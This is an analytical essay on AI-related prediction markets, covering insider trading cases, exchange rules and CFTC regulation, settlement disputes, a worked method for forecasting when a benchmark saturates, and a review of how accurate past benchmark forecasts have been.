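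Astral Codex Ten takes roughly the first view, arguing that insider trading hurts other traders but helps everyone who reads the price. This is true for a single trade, but over time the harm to traders can also reach readers. Suppose outsiders think an event has a 50% chance, a share $\lambda$ of all orders comes from insiders who know the outcome, and the rest are random. A dealer should then put the chance at $(1+\lambda)/2$ after an order to buy Yes and at $(1-\lambda)/2$ after an order to sell. To avoid losing money, the dealer has to set the buying and selling prices at least $\lambda$ apart. If one order in ten comes from an insider, the dealer buys at 45 cents and sells at 55. At those prices, outsiders with modest but real knowledge no longer find it worthwhile to trade.

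Insiders may also hide what they know. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the heads of several AI companies had signed. Ten days before its release, an insider opened a Manifold market on whether a well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear that month. Outsiders quickly pushed the price down to 10%. Several insiders then bought Yes, and some agreed not to pay more than 55% so they could keep buying at a low price. They also filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some outsiders that the market was a prank.

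The price stayed near 50% for much of the remaining time. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but he couldn't tell whether they expected the statement in May or later. He estimated a 55% chance of May, bet on No and lost. The public learned something from the insiders' trades, since 50% was closer to the truth than 10%, but far less than the insiders knew.

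The market also created a risk for the Center for AI Safety, which needed time to collect signatures and brief the press. The center asked the market's creator to delete the page. He sold his Yes shares and took the market off the public listings, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. The statement still came out on schedule. One signatory profited from knowing the planned hour of release. She stayed up refreshing the web page and said she bought only once the text was public. Her trades took the price from 59% to 92%.

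### Trading on AI releases and company secrets

Real money has made these cases more serious. Early in 2026, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI did not reveal the person's name or trades. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies forbid employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

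The analytics firm Unusual Whales searched for similar trades in Polymarket's transactions, which are public on the blockchain. It flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, including some on the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In one case, described in Tech Times's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

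That looks suspicious, but it isn't proof. Some new accounts will bet on almost any expected launch, and a search for well-timed winners will always find a few. A better test would compare these accounts with all new accounts that placed similar bets and lost. Leaks reported by journalists and codenamed models on public test sites also give outsiders honest reasons to bet shortly before a release.

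Prosecutors have brought a more detailed case against a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, a return of roughly 44% in seven weeks. The office charged him on 27 May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and these remain allegations. The CFTC's separate civil case concerns Google's yearly search rankings, not an AI release, but employees could trade on release dates and benchmark scores in the same way. Google told OPB in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) that he had found the material with a tool available to all its employees. It called betting on such information a serious breach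 of its policies and placed him on leave.

### What the law and the exchanges forbid

US law comes closer to the second view in the MMLU argument. As the law firm Gesmer Updegrove explains, the CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers trading on important non-public information in breach of an existing duty. Knowing more than other traders does not by itself break the rule. An employee who bets on a score from an internal document may be breaking it, while a member of the public who correctly guesses the identity of a codenamed model owes no such duty. A laboratory's staff policy therefore matters in court, because it helps to establish what the employee had promised.

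Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the exchanges once courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their trades added a useful signal. In March 2026, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported the change along with promises of action from lawmakers and regulators. Kalshi has suspended an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast and fined them more than $20,000, according to Tech Times. In June, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

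Polymarket's ban on trading by people who can influence the outcome is especially relevant to release dates. A manager who holds $50,000 of contracts on "not before November" has a financial reason to delay an October release, for example by looking for another bug. Such a trade makes the price more accurate only because the manager changes the release date that the market is supposed to forecast.

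Better records may make enforcement easier. On 23 November 2026, the CFTC published a rule on how exchanges report event contracts, along with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. The requirements take effect in stages, some no earlier than late July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

A second CFTC rule, approved on 4 December, sets out how the commission will decide whether contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming are against the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that it takes effect in 60 days. AI releases and test scores are not on that list, but the June draft included considerations that fit AI contracts well. The commission would weigh whether a contract produces useful information against the risks of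 manipulation, leaks and misuse by insiders, according to Akin's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*.

### Changing the settlement

A trader can also try to win by influencing whoever settles the contract. The clearest documented attempt involved the Ukraine minerals deal, when holders of Yes contracts pressed for a new vote while Polymarket's staff were away. AI contracts may create a similar incentive to influence a leaderboard or a test's graders, but that isn't evidence that anyone has tried.

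The dispute over Claude Mythos was a different kind of problem, because the exchange itself added to the contract's terms. Polymarket opened the contract in March 2026, after a leak about the model, and promised to pay if Anthropic released Mythos or a model with all the leaked characteristics. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable, a model from the same family. Shortly afterwards, Polymarket added that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Traders who had bet on other dates objected that Fable was much more limited than the leaked model. Fanpage.it reported the next day that it was still unclear who would be paid. Whatever its merits, the clarification came after the release and could have decided who received the money.

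### Information or gambling

In 2007, the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could substantially improve public and private decisions. In June 2025, when American bombers were on their way to strike Iran's nuclear sites, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of a strike, while markets gave a 58% chance of one that week. Asterisk also found 196 markets on tariffs, with $144 million of trading, and argues that they gave businesses new and accurate information. Astral Codex Ten makes the more modest claim that, during protests in Iran, a market giving the country's leader a 20% chance of soon losing power helped readers judge how much the news mattered.

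More than 80% of Polymarket's trading is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections, and Kalshi depends even more on sport. Astral Codex Ten, which long promoted prediction markets, now calls them mostly "degenerate gambling" and cites a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. US states accuse the exchanges of running illegal gambling businesses, avoiding taxes and letting minors take part. In August 2026, the New York City Council began investigating the marketing of four platforms, including Kalshi and Polymarket, with particular concern for young people (CBS News, *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*).

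Defenders reply that entertainment brings in traders who may later move to more serious questions. Google's internal prediction market used amusing questions for this purpose in 2005. So far there is little sign of such a shift on the large exchanges. By Asterisk's count, trading on potentially useful questions peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026. Accuracy on those questions had not improved since early 2025 either. The count comes from an essay by someone who runs a company selling AI forecasts, a rival product, but the decline is in the exchanges' own data.

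Still, football bets on Kalshi don't make its AI prices wrong. The stronger criticism is that many of the AI questions settle within a week or a month and depend on Arena's votes, so a company choosing a supplier or an official drafting a law can learn little from them. The questions Astral Codex Ten would like answered, such as whether scaling up current methods will produce human-level AI, are distant, conditional or hard to settle. Even accurate forecasts may go unused. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years, but its former technology chief concedes in Asterisk that institutions have hardly used them.

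Whether a price is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a team can spend $200,000 now on a harder benchmark, and expects to lose $1 million if the current one saturates before a replacement is ready. It should start work if the chance of saturation is above 20%. If a thin contract has offers at 15 and 21 cents, the team can't tell whether the chance is above 20%. But if the price is 40 cents, the team can act on it even if the contract won't pay out for four years, because at 4% interest that price is consistent only with beliefs between about 30% and 47%.

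## Estimating when a benchmark will saturate

To judge whether a price of 40 cents is too low, a forecaster needs an estimate that doesn't come from the market. For a benchmark, they can make one in an afternoon by fitting a curve to past scores, comparing the rate of progress with that on other benchmarks, adjusting for how people will run and report the test, and spreading probability over a range of dates.

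In this invented example, the best score on a new test rose from 20% in January 2026 to 60% in January 2027. A contract pays $1 if an independent tester publishes a score of 90% by the end of June 2028.

### Fitting the curve

Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the maximum. The usual model of this S-shape is the logistic curve, which turns into a straight line when the forecaster plots log-odds instead of scores. If $s$ is the score, $L$ the ceiling and $t$ the time,

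$$\ln\frac{s}{L-s} = a + bt.$$

With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 60% means odds of 3 to 2, so the odds grew sixfold in a year. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, another sixfold increase. The curve therefore reaches 90% after another 12 months, in January 2028.

Now suppose that faulty questions cap the score at 95%. The odds become 20/75, 60/35 and 90/5. They grew 6.4-fold in the first year and have to grow 10.5-fold more, which takes

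$$\frac{\ln 10.5}{\ln 6.43} = 1.26 \text{ years, or about 15 months.}$$

Lower ceilings have a much larger effect:

| Ceiling | Months from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 |
| 98% | 13 |
| 95% | 15 |
| 92% | 20 |
| 91% | 24 |
| 90% or lower | Never |

On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster should also subtract the score expected from guessing. With four options, guessing would score 25%, so a score of 60% gives odds of 35 to 40 rather than 60 to 40.

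With more than two scores, the forecaster keeps those that set a record and fits a line to their log-odds. Scores near 0% or 100% should count for less because their log-odds are less precise. On a 50-question test, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1.0 at a score of 2% but 0.3 at 60%.

### Can so few points support a curve?

The main objection to this method is that S-curves predict the future badly even when they fit past data very well. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that growth is nearly exponential while a quantity is far below its ceiling, so early data show the growth rate but almost nothing about where growth will stop. Forecasters who fit the curve to such data tend to put the turning point close to the present and get the final level badly wrong. One peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 infections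 would total 14.12 million worldwide, but the count had passed ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, adds that fitting software tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as its settings allow.

Something similar may have happened with AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons and projected a plateau in the near future. METR's plot still showed an exponential rise when its last point, Claude Mythos, was added in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). A few more months of data can't rule out a plateau, but S-curves do worst when a measure has no known maximum, as is the case with time horizons.

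Benchmarks are more favourable, because no score can pass 100%. Sandberg and colleagues note that a known ceiling removes one of the unknowns. It doesn't remove the uncertainty about shape. Three curves that pass through 20% and 60% a year apart give quite different dates:

| Curve | Score six months later | Months from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | 9 |
| Logistic | 79% | 12 |
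| Gompertz (slows down earlier) | 75% | 16.5 |

Real data are often not enough to choose between these curves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on five well-known benchmarks, each with only 7 to 10 records. The logistic and Gompertz curves fitted almost equally well on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics tests, even though it must eventually pass 100%. On HumanEval, a coding test, the best-fitting curve levelled off at an impossible 104%.

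The objection is strongest at the bottom of the curve. Suppose the best system solves 1 of 50 questions, and a year later the best system solves 10. The curve then reaches 90% in another 17 months. If the earlier system had solved one more question, perhaps by luck, the curve would take 24 months. In the middle of the range, the three curves agree on the score six months ahead to within five points, which is good enough for many purposes. Near the top, the date depends mostly on the ceiling, and more past scores help little in estimating the ceiling until progress has visibly slowed.

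### How long other benchmarks lasted

A forecaster can check the curve against the lifetimes of similar benchmarks. Among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and the way the benchmarks were selected makes lifetimes look longer than they are. A benchmark taken from company reports had to appear in at least five of them, so one that everyone dropped after a few months was unlikely to be included. Their index also counts a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are low but close together, so the 42.9% is not the share of newer benchmarks on which systems had passed 90%.

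Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index treats test size. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret, too few to show that secrecy has no effect.

The pace of progress on recent benchmarks is more informative than their age. Epoch AI lists the best scores at the start and end of 2025 for the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and the survey gives some starting scores both without and with it. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores.

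| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Growth in odds | Months from 60% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40.7% | 34-fold | 6 |
| FrontierMath, counting o3 | 24% | 40.7% | 2.2-fold | 28 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 82% | 8.5-fold | 10 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 8.2-fold | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 80.9% | 3.5-fold | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified, counting o3 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 1.7-fold | 42 |

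The invented test's sixfold growth is within the usual range, so the 12-month estimate for it is believable. The table also shows how much the starting point matters, since the FrontierMath estimate is either 6 or 28 months depending on whether the forecaster includes one announcement.

Such a comparison works only if the test and the harness stay the same. GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. The gap between them, in log-odds, equals three and a half years of progress at the invented test's pace. A forecaster who took an early score from one harness and a late score from the other would mistake the change of harness for a large gain in ability.

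New versions of a test cause the same problem. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and new task sets. A system with twice another's time horizon on the old set typically had 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one, so joining the two series would exaggerate the speed of progress. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both versions, and few benchmarks have that many.

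### Releases, attention, cost and reporting

The curve describes what a new model would score if a company released one that day, but companies release models at intervals, so the crossing comes with the next strong release. If a contender appears every two months, the average delay is one month. The contract also requires an independent score, which might take another month. These two delays move the estimate from 15 months to 17.

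It is harder to estimate how many months sooner a benchmark will saturate because laboratories are focusing on it. According to Epoch AI, some companies have staff whose job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic often lists that benchmark first when it announces a model. Yet SWE-bench Verified had the slowest growth in the table. If companies were already working on a benchmark during the period the forecaster's data covers, the trend includes their effort, and adjusting for it again would count it twice. An adjustment makes more sense for a new benchmark that companies have only just begun to report.

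Limits on cost can matter more than the factors above. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness that allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It scored about 33%, compared with 62.2% for the best public harness known to use the same model. They forecast that models would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best harnesses and around January 2028 with the simple one. A forecaster should therefore fit the curve only to scores that the contract would accept.

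Forecasters also have to consider whether a high score will be published. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected companies not to publish Cybench scores, because a high score might suggest that a model was dangerous. The best published score still rose to 82%. On RE-Bench, the final figure came from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better.

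### Prediction from training compute

Researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores from something closer to a cause of progress than the date, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected thousands of models with publicly available weights. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve of score against training compute, which 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below. They then checked the curve on models released in the following months.

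On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve for hard competition mathematics kept rising because newer models scored higher with the same compute. These are good results, but the test covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so it didn't test forecasts for larger models. The curve also leaves out the top 2% of models, and a single one of those models can settle a contract.

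The larger obstacle is missing data. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 selected closed models, including all of those released in 2026, which are the most likely to set records.

### Prediction from a common ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so researchers can estimate a general ability, project it forward, and convert it into a score on the test they care about. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of doing this or skipping it. They used 38 models, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the later record scores. The typical errors were:

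| Route to the predicted score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through Arena score | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through a common factor in benchmark scores | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Predicting from the date was more accurate than predicting from compute with both indirect methods. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so an error of 8 points is closer to a best case than to the error to expect in forecasts a year ahead.

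They then made real forecasts, using release dates and Arena scores. They drew a straight line through the Arena scores of record-setting models over time, and fitted an S-curve from Arena score to benchmark score. The outcomes are Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best harnesses | 87% | 80.9% |
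| Cybench, best harnesses | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The forecast was too high on the benchmark closest to its ceiling and too low on the other two. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That omission probably explains much of the underestimate on those two benchmarks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On its scale, the best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year. If the invented test's odds grow sixfold a year at that rate, climbing from 60% to 90% would require a gain of 0.55 units. But the paper also found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The climb would take 19 months at the old speed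 and under 10 at the new one.

A forecast made with their method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as the worst case, just before reasoning models arrived, so a slight error is encouraging. They are less confident about new benchmarks. If every model so far scores close to zero, the data can't show how hard the test is, and the method tends to overestimate its difficulty. An overestimate of 0.2 units would make the predicted date more than four months too late.

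A single ability score also leaves out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on a test of recognising places in images. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used data on 96 model configurations to predict scores on each of four tests of paid or practical work from the other benchmarks. Three ability scores predicted better than one with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu used a single snapshot from July 2026, so the result doesn't show whether one score or three would forecast better.

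### Prediction from task difficulty

A forecaster who knows how long each task takes a skilled person can also convert a forecast of METR's time horizon into a predicted score. Suppose that every task on the invented test takes the same time, and that a model's odds of success are proportional to its time horizon. The odds need to grow sixfold, so the horizon has to double 2.6 times. At the doubling time of about five months that Ho and colleagues derive from their trend, this takes 13 months, close to the 12 months estimated from the curve. If the test mixed short and long tasks, the score would take longer to rise, because models would complete the short tasks much earlier than the long ones.

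The evidence for this route is thinner. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated 41 models' abilities in narrow areas of mathematics and predicted which unseen questions each would answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher probability of success to the one it got right about 80% of the time. This is useful for shortening tests, but all 41 models already existed, while a forecaster has to predict the abilities of models that nobody has built yet.

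### From one date to a distribution

The adjusted estimate is 17 months, one month before the contract's deadline. Treating that estimate as exact would make a payout look almost certain, which is too confident.

The range of dates should extend further after the central estimate than before it. If the odds might grow at half or double the expected speed, a 12-month wait becomes 24 months or 6. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, expected scores on RE-Bench to reach the human level around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score passed that level before the end of 2025, a year ahead of the central date and close to the early end of the range.

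A forecast should also allow for sudden jumps. The announcement of o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 71.7%, which doubled the odds. At the invented test's pace, a gain of that size would take about five months. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, which would take 18 months at that pace, while the RE-Bench score barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.61. Since the invented test is already at 60%, the SWE-bench jump is the better guide. A forecaster also shouldn't assume that progress will continue at the speed of a jump, since FrontierMath's odds only doubled in the year after o3.

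The distribution below combines these judgements. Most of the weight is on a ceiling near 95%, with a 10% chance that 90% is out of reach. There is a 20% chance of a jump that saves five months. For the remaining uncertainty, the actual wait has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.7 of its median $m$, so the chance of success within $d$ months is

$$P(T \le d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(d/m)}{0.414}\right),$$

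where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor of 1.7 roughly matches the spread between benchmarks in 2025, when the climb from 60% to 90% would have taken between 6 and 17 months at the paces measured from before o3.

| Ceiling | Weight | Median wait without a jump | Median wait with a jump | Chance by end of June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 25% | 15 months | 10 months | 72% |
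| 95% | 45% | 17 months | 12 months | 61% |
| 92% | 20% | 22 months | 17 months | 36% |
| 90% or lower | 10% | Never | Never | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 53%. The same calculation gives 23% by the end of 2027, 72% by the end of 2028 and 86% by the end of 2029.

These weights are judgements, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If the chance of a ceiling at or below 90% were 25% instead of 10%, the estimate for June 2028 would fall from 53% to 44%.

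### Comparing the estimate with a price

Suppose that in January 2027 the best offer to buy the June 2028 contract is 38 cents and the best offer to sell is 42. With a one-cent fee, a Yes contract costs 43 cents. The forecaster expects 53 cents back in 18 months, which is worth 50 cents today at 4% interest. That looks like a profit of 7 cents.

But the other traders may know something that the forecaster doesn't. With one-third of the weight on the forecast and the rest on the market price, as in the AIA Forecaster's test on busy markets, the combined probability is 44%. A contract with that chance of paying is worth 42 cents today, which is less than it costs. In a thin market the forecaster might weight the forecast and the price equally, which gives a value of 44 cents, but the expected profit is still less than a cent, so the forecaster shouldn't buy in either case.

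Better information about the ceiling could change that. Suppose the forecaster pays specialists to check a sample of the questions, concludes that the ceiling is at least 95%, and raises the estimate to 65%. Since the other traders haven't seen the check, equal weights are easier to defend, and the combined probability is about 52%. The contract is worth 49 or 50 cents today and costs 43, so buying makes sense if enough contracts are for sale near that price for the expected profit to cover the specialists' fee.

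## How accurate benchmark forecasts have been

An estimate like the 53% for the invented test deserves trust only if similar estimates have been right before. Several groups have recorded forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021. Most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were far too low. Those for the end of 2025 were much more accurate, but most came from people who followed AI closely and expected fast progress. Forecasts from a broader panel of experts were still too low.

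### The MATH surprise of 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on Hypermind gave probability distributions for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years. The first results came in after ten months:

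| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video clips) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to almost double, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

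Hypermind limited how wide a forecast distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but hardly explains the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

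The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%. The forecasters were still at fault for giving almost no chance to a jump of that size. But a single result is weak evidence of bias when resolving the forecasts a day earlier would have turned an underestimate into an overestimate.

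Forecasters could have seen from older benchmarks that such a jump was possible. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. Researchers had also tested very few systems on MATH by 2021, so nobody had much idea how hard it would be for a system built with mathematics in mind.

### Experts and superforecasters

For the second round, which resolved in June 2023, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score, from GPT-4, was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his. The MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range for it.

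Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so he had no results for judging its two groups and instead compared their forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. Metaculus had an extra year of news, so this was a sensible stopgap, but it favoured any group that agreed with Metaculus.

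Results for the tournament arrived later. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

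| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' 8.6% forecast for the olympiad is close to the 8% Christiano had published a few months earlier. The superforecasters also seem to have missed some recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised it considerably in the final stage.

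Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the experts' better results on AI are only weak evidence that they forecast it better. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected direct-air capture to remove far more carbon dioxide than it did, and the experts' forecast was again higher. Experts may expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which could explain why their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

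*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, interprets Steinhardt's contest differently. It says machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin, because no group of them had registered numerical forecasts in the first year. Steinhardt instead judged them by informal conversations and by a remark that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. He suspected that the researchers did better in 2023 partly because they had to write down a number and could win something for being right. People who volunteer a forecast may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

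Individual tournament participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the rule. Many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly, which suits a trend rule, so the result is weaker evidence about AI benchmarks. Extending the trend in MATH scores in 2021 would also have failed to predict Minerva's score.

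### Benchmarks and other signs of progress

Forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks without underestimating AI progress in general. In 2019, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear outcomes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, about half the outcomes should fall above the median.

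The forecasts showed no bias across all questions combined, but benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of published papers were lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When a forecast was too high, it was usually much too high. More outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, a range that should contain four times as many.

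One possible explanation, which Prieto offered but doubted, is that AI systems get better at tests faster than people pay attention to them or put them to use. One of the computing measures covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers posted in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most questions also resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

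The forecasts weren't very accurate in either direction. About 70% of them scored better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range, which earns a logarithmic score of zero. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Having more forecasters or a shorter wait made no measurable difference. Even before 2022, forecasters didn't consistently underestimate progress. Forecasts on an older set of 34 AI questions, which Metaculus had put to some of its best forecasters and to AI safety experts, showed no bias, and those on its 11 numerical questions scored 1.77 on average. A separate analysis from July 2021 found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

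### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and ranked them on a leaderboard. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

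Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |

The shares in the last column average 81%, almost exactly what they should. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.) These forecasters did much better than Hypermind's did in 2022. However, only about 40% of those who answered a benchmark question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

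The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who responded before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who responded after it. A third of the ranked respondents had answered before the announcement, and the median for the two groups combined happened to be 40%. If the survey had opened a month later, the median would probably have been close to 50%.

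The later respondents also started from a high figure. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. According to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI's announced o3 score of 71.7% was the best of five attempts at each problem, so the survey's rules excluded it. The best score that counted at the end of December was 62%. Some respondents still started from 72%, argued that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve, and forecast about 90%.

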